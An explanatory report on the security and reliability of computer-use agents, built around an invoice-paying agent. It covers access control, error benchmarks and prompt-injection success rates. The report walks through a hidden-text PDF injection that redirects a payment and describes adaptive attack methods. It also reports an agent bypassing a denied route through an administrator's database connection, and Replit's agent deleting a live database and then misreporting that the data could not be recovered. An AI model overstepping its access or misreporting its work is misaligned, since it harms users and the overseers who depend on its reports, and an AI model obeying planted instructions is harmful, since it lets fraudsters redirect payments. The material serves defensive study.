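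The general remedy is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. For the invoice agent, the most useful step is probably to give it its own account. If the accounting software supports different roles, the company can let the agent enter payments but prevent it from releasing them, editing supplier records or opening the payroll. The software's logs will also show which entries came from the agent. But if several employees use the agent, its account needs enough access for all of them, and the deputy problem returns. The harness must then check each request against the rights of the person who made it.

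Credentials can also be restricted to certain operations or set to expire soon. Both limits reduce what a thief can do with a stolen credential. The model doesn't need to see passwords either. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that Google's browser agent asks the user before Chrome signs in with a saved password, and that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

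It is harder to decide in advance which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested two ways of narrowing access on 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Giving each agent only the permissions its department might need removed 27.9% of the excess exposure, a measure that gives riskier permissions more weight. Adding a small classifier that read each task description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task required raised the reduction to 84.4%.

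However, the classifier removed at least one needed permission from 21% of the 100 tasks Noyan held back for testing, so those tasks would fail or have to wait for someone to grant it. Noyan had set a limit of 10% before the experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model used for comparison, came closer to that limit at 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions more often. The 84.4% figure includes permissions the classifier removed by mistake, so it overstates the benefit. An attacker who can influence the task description might also get the classifier to grant too many permissions.

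An agent's access could also change during a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving an agent a small permanent set of permissions and leasing it others for a limited time. Each lease uses part of the agent's budget, with larger amounts for powerful permissions and repeated requests. The proposal leaves open whether making these amounts visible would reduce excess access without blocking legitimate work.

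An *allow list* specifies the sites an agent may reach and blocks all others. Chrome's design has two lists for each task, one for sites the agent may read and another for sites where it may also click and type. The version Google first released tracked only the second list. Such lists keep an agent away from unrelated sites but don't control what it does on a permitted one. If the accounting and payroll software share a web address, an allow list lets the agent reach both.

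An agent in a sandbox can still act through any account it is connected to. Anthropic tells Cowork users that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". If the sandbox contains a browser with a bookkeeper's login, the agent can enter a false payment without leaving the sandbox. Sandboxes have also had security flaws, so it is safer to keep valuable credentials out of even those that seem secure.

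### Why a click is hard to restrict

Narrow permissions are easiest to enforce when the agent acts through specific functions. These two requests might enter the same payment:

```
enter_payment(supplier=118, invoice=5530, amount=4200)
click(x=405, y=157)
```

When an agent makes an API call to pay invoice 5530 from supplier 118, the harness can check that the supplier exists, that the invoice is unpaid and that the amount is below a limit. If the agent pays by clicking on the screen instead, the click contains none of this information, and its effect depends on what is at that point on the screen.

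Blocking particular actions doesn't solve this. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, tried to keep a browser agent away from the website Hacker News by forbidding it to open the address directly, but the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that people write high-level policies, such as "no payments above 5,000 euros", while the agent acts through clicks and commands. Reliable enforcement needs *complete mediation*, a check on every possible way of performing an operation. In an accounting program, for example, a user might be able to save a payment with a button, the Enter key or a menu, and the check would have to cover all three.

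Function calls can be safer than clicks, but that advantage comes from functions that do one narrow thing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, is easier to inspect than a click but usually has more direct power over files and programs.

*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues that websites should offer such functions for common tasks like searching and checking out, though it acknowledges that they won't cover the whole web at first. Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon make a comparable change by offering their functions through MCP. They note that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt TLS, the encryption used by secure web addresses.

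### Access control for agents that click

Researchers have therefore looked for points where a click's meaning is clear enough to check. Meng and colleagues check the request that the browser sends to the website, because whatever the agent clicks to place an order, the browser eventually sends the shop an order request. Their system, ceLLMate, is a Chrome extension that intercepts these requests. A website supplies a map from requests to actions such as "place order", along with a set of possible rules. Before the task begins, a language model selects the rules that fit what the user asked for, such as a maximum price of 50 dollars, and the user confirms them. Because the model hasn't yet read any web pages, hostile text on a page can't influence its choice.

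*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that uses the elements of a web page to determine what an agent may do. A browser already distinguishes a button, which can submit a form, from a heading, which can't. INTACT's harness allows only the actions that an element supports, and it asks the user before acting on content from a third party. It also shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement containing the words "click Pay" doesn't influence the decision about the Pay button.

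*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that looks for the function in the app's code that a click would trigger. Developers prepare rules in advance with help from a language model, and these rules depend on what the user wants and on the circumstances. For example, a rule can check a file's location if the user asked to delete that particular file, or require a backup if the user asked for a general clean-up. A service in the operating system checks the rule before the action goes through.

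| System | Security result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ceLLMate | Blocked all 12 simulated attacks on the code-hosting site GitLab | 7.25% to 15% more time to navigate pages; no measurement of completed tasks |
| INTACT | 12.8% of attacks got past the planning model, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent | Disrupted 3.7% of tasks |
| CSAgent | Blocked 99.36% of attacks on average | 9.33% average drop in completed tasks; 6.83% more delay |

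These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best. In the ceLLMate test, scripts stood in for an agent fully controlled by an attacker. This was a demanding test of enforcement, but every attack needed an action that the rules prohibited. Meng and colleagues also had to build GitLab's map by hand, and actions missing from a map get no protection. Tasks may also fail because the wrong rules are chosen. On shopping tasks whose rules needed a value such as a price limit, the three models tested got both the rule and the value right between 81% and 97% of the time.

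With INTACT, the 12.8% of attacks that got through could at most trigger a request for the user's consent, so safety then depends on the user's answer. The system also trusts what a website itself delivers. An invoice in a company's webmail would apparently count as the mail site's own content, although the model would still receive it separately from the page's buttons.

CSAgent reduces task completion much more than its average on tasks that depend on outside information. Gong and colleagues tested it on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in data the agent reads. Attack success fell from 47.18% to 1.97%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 53.75% to 35.48%. On tasks in the workplace chat app Slack, completion fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. CSAgent treated email and web content as untrusted and blocked actions that depended on it, and the test ended each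 task at the first block. In real use, a person could approve the action and let the agent continue. An invoice agent depends on email for almost everything, so it would probably need many such approvals.

None of the three systems clearly fits the invoice agent's last step, which takes place in old desktop software. ceLLMate and INTACT work in a browser. CSAgent can control other apps, but Gong and colleagues derived its rules for screen-based apps from the apps' source code, which a company that bought its accounting software probably doesn't have. The company would have to rely mainly on a restricted account and the few inputs the harness allows.

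Actions that the rules permit can also cause harm. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows purchases below 50 dollars. An agent could get around it by making two purchases of 49 dollars. ceLLMate can count purchases to prevent this, but Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Even a good limit on totals allows some errors. If the invoice agent may pay existing suppliers up to 5,000 euros a day, the rule will stop it from paying 42,000 instead of 4,200, but not from paying 4,200 to the wrong supplier.

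## Mistakes on ordinary tasks

An invoice agent can pay 4,200 euros to the wrong supplier without exceeding its permissions or being attacked. Developers need to know how often such mistakes happen, and a single success rate is not enough to show this. An agent that always fails the same few tasks can have the same success rate as one that occasionally fails any task, and the rate may leave out damage the agent caused while working.

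### Capability, reliability and safe completion

*Capability* is whether an agent can do a task. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds when it repeats the task. *Safe completion* means finishing the task without damaging anything else. If the invoice agent enters the furniture payment correctly once, it is capable of the task. If it does so in 97 runs out of 100, it is 97% reliable. If it also overwrote the supplier's address in some of those 97 runs, its rate of safe completion is lower.

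| | Nothing else damaged | Something else damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The payment is correct | The payment is correct, but the agent has overwritten the supplier's address |
| Task not completed | The agent can't find the purchase order and stops | The agent deletes another draft payment, then gives up |

A benchmark that checks only the payment counts both cases in the top row as successes. The company might well prefer an agent that stops and asks over one that pays the bill but corrupts the supplier's record.

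### How errors add up over a long task

A simple model treats a task as a chain of *n* steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance of completing the task is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

```
P(success) = p^n

0.99^50  = 0.605
0.999^50 = 0.951
```

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only about 61% of 50-step tasks. To complete 95%, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

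Real steps are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 50 steps each and gets 1% of the steps wrong, for 50 errors in total. If the errors are spread at random, about 61 tasks succeed. If the same 50 errors all occur in five difficult tasks, 95 succeed.

Errors tend to cluster. An agent that opens the wrong supplier's record at step 5 of a 50-step task will do the remaining steps on that record, and each may look correct. Errors can also share a cause. If the agent misreads one supplier's date format, it will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier.

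The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task, but an agent that checks a new screenshot after each action can often see that a click missed and try again. If it makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, only 0.2% of steps ruin the task. Its success rate over 50 steps then rises from 61% to about 90%.

An agent can recover from an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. A missed click usually shows on the next screenshot, but a wrong digit in an account number is harder to spot. The agent also can't take back an email it has sent. Retrying can do further harm, such as entering the same payment twice.

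### Succeeding every time

The invoice agent does much the same job each morning, so the company needs it to succeed repeatedly. In 2024 the AI company Sierra published *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, with a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same task. To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

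```
pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs of a task, its pass^2 for that task is 36/45, or 80%.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on every task has a pass^8 of about 43%. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use because the developer can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, while the first might fail any task on any run. In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but fewer than 25% in all eight runs.

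Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k requires all *k* to succeed. If each run independently has a 50% chance of success, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not payments, where each attempt can send money before anyone compares the results.

### Operator's errors in 2025

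OpenAI measured ordinary mistakes before it released Operator in January 2025. It took a version of the model without safeguards and ran it on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. OpenAI found 13 errors, eight of which a user could reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe:

- The agent sent an email to the wrong person.
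- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- In two cases, it wrongly removed labels from a large number of emails.

Entering a date is among the simplest things an agent does, but a wrong date on a medication reminder could make someone ill. The harm an error does depends on what the step affects, so a count of errors alone is a poor measure of risk.

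In a separate test, OpenAI found that when the model had to transfer a long string of characters, such as a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the string off the screen instead of copying and pasting it, which led it to misread characters. This matters for payments because a bank account number is a similar string, and it is another reason to have a helper function look the number up.

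OpenAI reported that asking users for confirmation cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The model tested and its error rate are now out of date, and the sample of 100 tasks was small, but few providers have published error counts for tasks chosen to be typical. Most later tests use tasks chosen to be hazardous.

### Harmless requests that end in harm

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took 40 OSWorld tasks that its agent could already complete and made 45 hazardous versions of them. It kept the instructions the same and changed only what was on the computer, for example by adding conflicting files, decoy content or protected settings. The easiest way to reach the goal then often caused damage, such as overwriting a file or changing permissions too broadly, but every task could still be completed safely.

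The agent achieved the stated goal in all 45 tasks, but did so safely in only 28 (62.2%). A benchmark that checked only the goal would have scored it at 100%, so an agent's success rate can be almost useless for judging its side effects. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan designed the tasks to make damage likely, so the 37.8% completed unsafely is not an estimate of how often agents do damage in an ordinary office.

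They also tried adding a guardrail, a second model that examines each proposed action and can block it. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, while safe completions stayed at 28. With so few tasks, a difference of two could be chance.

The best guardrail did fairly well on single actions. Given the instruction, the current screen and the next action, it correctly labeled 79.9% of 324 examples as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. It did much worse on actions taken from the hazardous tasks, probably in part because the harm in those tasks depends on details of the computer's state. For example, saving a file under a certain name is harmless unless a different file already has that name.

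Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents on 300 requests that sound harmless. In 159 of the tasks, the danger comes from something the agent encounters, such as a phishing page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent's own actions cause the harm. For example, a user asks it to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document contains confidential passwords. The table gives the share of tasks in which an agent did harm in at least one of three runs.

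| System | Danger in what the agent comes across | Harm from the agent's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 dividing up the work | 93.1% | 92.2% |

The right-hand column is closer to ordinary mistakes, because phishing pages and pop-ups are attempts to deceive. Counting the worst of three runs can also make the figures higher than the rate for a single run. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's figure over all 300 tasks was 73.0%, but its rate per run could be from about 24%, if each affected task went wrong once, to 73%, if each went wrong all three times.

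Ding and colleagues found that the models' safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps and rarely later. This works when the request itself is suspicious, but in these tasks the danger often appeared only after work had begun. Dividing a task between models made the problem worse, because the model that did the clicking received only fragments of the task. For example, a model instructed to type a number into the account field may have no invoice to check it against.

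The Claude 4.5 models date from 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since, so these percentages don't describe current agents. The tests are more useful for showing developers which failures to look for. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, which automates part of that search by making small changes to harmless instructions to find versions that lead an agent to do harm. The method can find rare failures before users encounter them, but it can't measure how common they are.

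### OpenAI's safety test of GPT-6 Astra

More recent figures come from OpenAI's own test of computer use. In its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a 2.4% rate of unintended behaviour, compared with 22.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding an automated reviewer lowered the rate to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. The drop from 22.0% to 1.8% therefore reflects both a better model and the reviewer, and adding the reviewer to the older model was enough to achieve most of it.

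OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains what this kind of test counts, but its figures are different. The agent works in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI counts outcomes the user didn't intend, such as an unauthorised transaction. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when the model should get the user's approval).

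| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Security weakened | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
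| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rate thus fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, not from 22.0% to 2.4%. In the announcement, OpenAI also compares its models with Anthropic's, using a simpler harness than the one in its products. OpenAI notes that the choice of harness can change a model's error rate, which probably explains the difference between the two sets of figures. Both sets show a large improvement.

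Some rates in the table are higher than the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks in which that kind of harm could occur. For an invoice agent, the row on transactions matters most. Even with the confirmation policy, GPT-6 Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rate in everyday work should be much lower. But the test doesn't count tasks that the agent merely fails to finish, so an agent with a low score can still be unreliable.

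In the announcement's version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of 9.5% and Claude Opus 5 had 11.5%. OpenAI wrote the test and trained its own model to be careful with consequential actions, so an outside test would be better evidence of how the companies' models compare.

To get a rate closer to that of daily use, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past tasks from its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, using simulated tools. A monitor checked the runs for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged run, an employee had asked GPT-6 Astra to create fake users in a test workspace. When it was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrator's connection to add them directly to the database.

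GPT-6 Astra may have been more careful in this simulation than it would be in real work. Its written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two cases of deleted data

Agents have also destroyed real data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but this instruction didn't remove its permission to write to the database. The agent also wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

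In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files during a routine operation. On many computers, a setting called HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. According to OpenAI, the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened when the user had given the agent full access to the computer.

Narrower access would probably have avoided both losses. For example, a sandbox limited to the project's folder would have prevented GPT-5.6 from reaching the user's other files.

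### Why total harm need not fall

The harm a company can expect from its agents' mistakes depends on how much work it gives them and what that work puts at stake, as well as on how often they go wrong:

```
expected harm = number of tasks × harmful errors per task × average cost of an error
```

In OpenAI's comparison, the middle term falls roughly ninefold, from 22.0% to 2.4%. If a company responded by giving its agent ten times as many tasks, there would be slightly more harm than before the improvement. If the new tasks also involved larger sums, the increase could be considerable.

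Agents are taking on longer work with less supervision. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep working while it waits. If nobody answers, it proceeds on sensible assumptions, although OpenAI intends it to wait before making consequential decisions. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack.

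Longer work gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI tested dots on sequences of related tasks in which the limits on what the agent was allowed to do often changed without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If each task carried the same independent risk as in the seven-task runs, only about 14% of the twelve-task runs would have contained a violation. Leftover information from earlier tasks may make later ones harder, though chance could explain part of the gap. None of the runs led to severe harm, and setting an explicit budget for the model's reasoning improved the twelve-task results.

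Newer models are not always more careful. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously misbehaved more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. After a different model, built for long-running work, took misaligned actions inside the company, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

Giving agents more work doesn't have to increase total harm. If the invoice agent takes over payments that a clerk used to enter, its errors replace the clerk's, and total harm falls if they are fewer or less costly. A company could also reasonably accept some extra mistakes in exchange for more completed work. The outcome depends largely on how much more money the company lets the agent put at risk as it improves. A company that moves to a better model and keeps the daily limit at 5,000 euros gets the full benefit of the lower error rate. But if it raises the limit to 50,000 after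 a few months without trouble, a single payment to the wrong supplier could cost ten times as much.

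## Prompt injection: when the agent obeys what it reads

A stranger can also use a prompt injection to make an invoice agent pay the wrong account. Because the agent's job is to read what suppliers send, the stranger needs only an email address and no password.

### A sentence in a supplier's PDF

Suppose a fraudster copies the furniture supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros, with the right logo, order number and amount. The fraudster also adds a sentence at the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI system that processes the invoice to pay into a different account.

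1. The harness fetches the email and extracts the text of the PDF. Extraction ignores colour, so the white sentence comes out with the rest.
2. The harness sends the text to the model as the result of a tool call.
3. The model compares the bill with the purchase order. The supplier, the chairs and the price all match.
4. The model treats the extra sentence as part of its task and types the fraudster's account number into the payment form.
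5. The payment appears in the accounting software with the expected supplier and the expected amount.

A bookkeeper who opens the PDF sees an ordinary bill, and the agent's clicks look ordinary because it fills in the same form every morning. A helper function that looks up the account number independently would stop this payment. But an attacker could use the hidden sentence to request something else, such as forwarding a competitor's prices from the company's mailbox.

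### Injections, jailbreaks and ordinary deception

| | Who attacks | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user or the developer | The model does something its provider trained it to refuse | A bookkeeper words a request so that the agent helps to forge receipts |
| Prompt injection | Someone who wrote content the agent reads | The model takes that content for an instruction from the user | The white sentence changes the account number |
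| Deception | Someone who wrote content the agent reads | The model believes something false | The agent pays a convincing bill for chairs that nobody delivered |

The last two differ in how a human clerk would respond. A clerk who noticed the white sentence would find it suspicious, because clerks don't get their instructions from invoices, but the same clerk might well pay for the missing chairs.

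Some text can deceive an agent without giving it any instructions. For example, a supplier's letter might falsely state that the firm has changed banks and give a new account number. This kind of letter also fools people. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still act on the false details, so a company whose agent scored perfectly on an injection test could still fall victim to invoice fraud.

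Companies also use different terms. OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override OpenAI's or the developer's instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection for hostile instructions in third-party content. The invoice agent is mainly exposed to indirect attacks, which have been harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones.

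### Why the model can confuse data with instructions

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types "delete all records" into the notes field of an accounting program, the program saves the phrase as text and doesn't run it as a command.

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool call so far as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but they are part of the same sequence. During training, the model learns to give text in tool results, such as a supplier's note, less authority than the user's words, but nothing in the software forces it to do so every time.

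Deleting everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work either, because legitimate documents are full of instructions. An invoice might contain instructions to pay within 30 days and to put a reference number on the transfer, and a good agent follows both. Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document depends on what the user wants, which the agent often can't tell from the wording alone.

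Screenshots make the problem harder. When the harness returns an email as text, it can label the whole passage as coming from outside. In a screenshot, the mail program's buttons, the supplier's message and perhaps an advertisement are all pixels, and the model has to work out from the layout who wrote what. An attacker can draw a box inside an email that resembles a message from the operating system. A filter that searches text for suspicious phrases can't check an image unless another program extracts the words first. A model may also read small or faint print that a busy person overlooks, although white text on a white background doesn't show up in a screenshot.

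Test results from early 2026 fit this account. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. The two environments used different tasks, so screenshots may not explain the whole difference.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, but companies calculate it in several ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a browser test in which an attacker had 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the scenarios (8.5%).

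Other tests estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If every attempt had the same chance *p* and the attempts were independent, the formula would be:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^k

p = 0.002, k = 15:   1 - 0.998^15 = 0.030
```

Anthropic reports that a single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3.0%, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

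This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken a weak scenario, further successes there don't add to the count, and more attempts on a strong scenario still fail. For example, if 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios were unbreakable and attacks on the last one worked 5.6% of the time, the average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and about 2.1% for 15 attempts, the latter being close to the reported figure. Other patterns would also fit, but they all require weak spots of some kind.

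The gap is wider for models that fail more often. On the same benchmark, single attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after 15 attempts, but the reported rate is 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the success rate against the older Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100, compared with the 99% expected if attempts were independent.

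An average may therefore not describe any actual agent. In the invented example above, 27 developers would be safe and one would face a 58% chance of a break-in within 15 attempts. None of them could tell from the published average whether they were the one at risk.

The type of attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. A *fixed* test replays a stored list of attacks. It is easy to run and gives every model the same attacks, but these become less effective as providers train against similar ones. An *adaptive* attacker improves its attacks based on how the model responds. In one adaptive method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a program generates many candidate attacks, drops those that fail and develops the promising ones until one works. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with a "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines techniques already known to be effective.

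Many tests lie between the two. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. But in Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the newest one.

Finally, a test can cover the model alone or the model with its protections. Anthropic reports results with and without its injection classifiers, which it calls probes. Its strongest setup, *auto mode*, adds another classifier that can block dangerous actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both.

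### The record since Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI reported in Operator's system card that 62% of its test injections succeeded against the model without mitigations and 23% succeeded with them. The lower rate was the state of the art at the time for a product on public sale.

Google's models were similarly vulnerable at first. SecurityWeek reported that the Tree of Attacks technique succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario, and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on such attacks. Google DeepMind published its methods in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which argues for specialised automated attackers but doesn't claim that the training would stop every adaptive attack.

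Anthropic has published the longest series of results for browsers. In the following table, the attacker had 10 attempts per scenario, and the models used extended reasoning before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
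| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The last two rows come from a revised set of scenarios, on which Opus 5 scored 2.09%, so small differences between the sets mean little. The safeguards have also changed. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with the safeguards then in use, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. In July, it reported 0.08% for the same model with auto mode.

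Stronger models are not reliably harder to hijack. VentureBeat reports that 5.9% of attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview, but 29.7% succeeded against its successor, Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Opus 5, yet it has the best score without safeguards. A developer who upgrades for better performance should therefore check the new model's injection results.

The test closest to the invoice agent's last step has the model operate a graphical interface in 14 scenarios, and Shade makes 200 attempts in each. Against Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 7 of the scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.54% succeeded, all in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Anthropic's model card for Fable 5.1 reports two successes in 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. That matches 11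 out of 14, so the scenarios were probably the same. If so, the number that an attacker could break within 200 attempts fell from 11 to one or two in about half a year.

Anthropic's injection classifiers helped less here than in the browser. They lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%, with successes still limited to one scenario, and left the rate for Fable 5.1 unchanged. With the classifiers, fewer attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but the attacker broke eight scenarios instead of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

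In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% for robustness against indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. A model should do well against an attacker used in its training, so developers can learn more from tests that use an outside attacker.

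### One benchmark for several companies

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark allows the best comparison between providers. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise systems or move money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models.

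The first version had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and a later version expanded the set to about 1,800 attacks. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | First version | Enlarged version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
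| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Figures are comparable only within a column, and even then not exactly. OpenAI counts 1,810 attacks in the enlarged version, while Anthropic counts 1,804. GPT-6 Astra ran with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection. This should favour GPT-6 Astra, so it can't explain Fable 5.1's lead. Gemini 4 Argon came out after these tests, so the Gemini 3.7 Flash result is only a rough guide to Google's current position.

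All three models tested on both versions did worse on the enlarged one, and the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled. The conditions differed slightly, because in the later run some requests went to an older Claude model when a classifier for hacking or biology intervened. Anthropic found that this made little difference to the results on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the most likely cause.

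The averages also understate the risk to agents that use graphical interfaces. Fable 5.1's 1.0% average combines 4.1% in graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tasks that used other tools. The relevant figure is 4.1% for the invoice agent's payment form and 0.0% for its mail connection.

Another public test ranks older models in a similar order. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard page, lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were 16.6% and 27.8%. Public benchmarks like this are becoming less useful for the newest models. Anthropic says its models are at or near the best possible score on most of them, and it has stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for that reason.

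Two months after Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But it also reported that the new model was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

### Attacks on products in use

Laboratory tests use mock websites and invented companies. Researchers have also attacked products that people can download, and have often succeeded.

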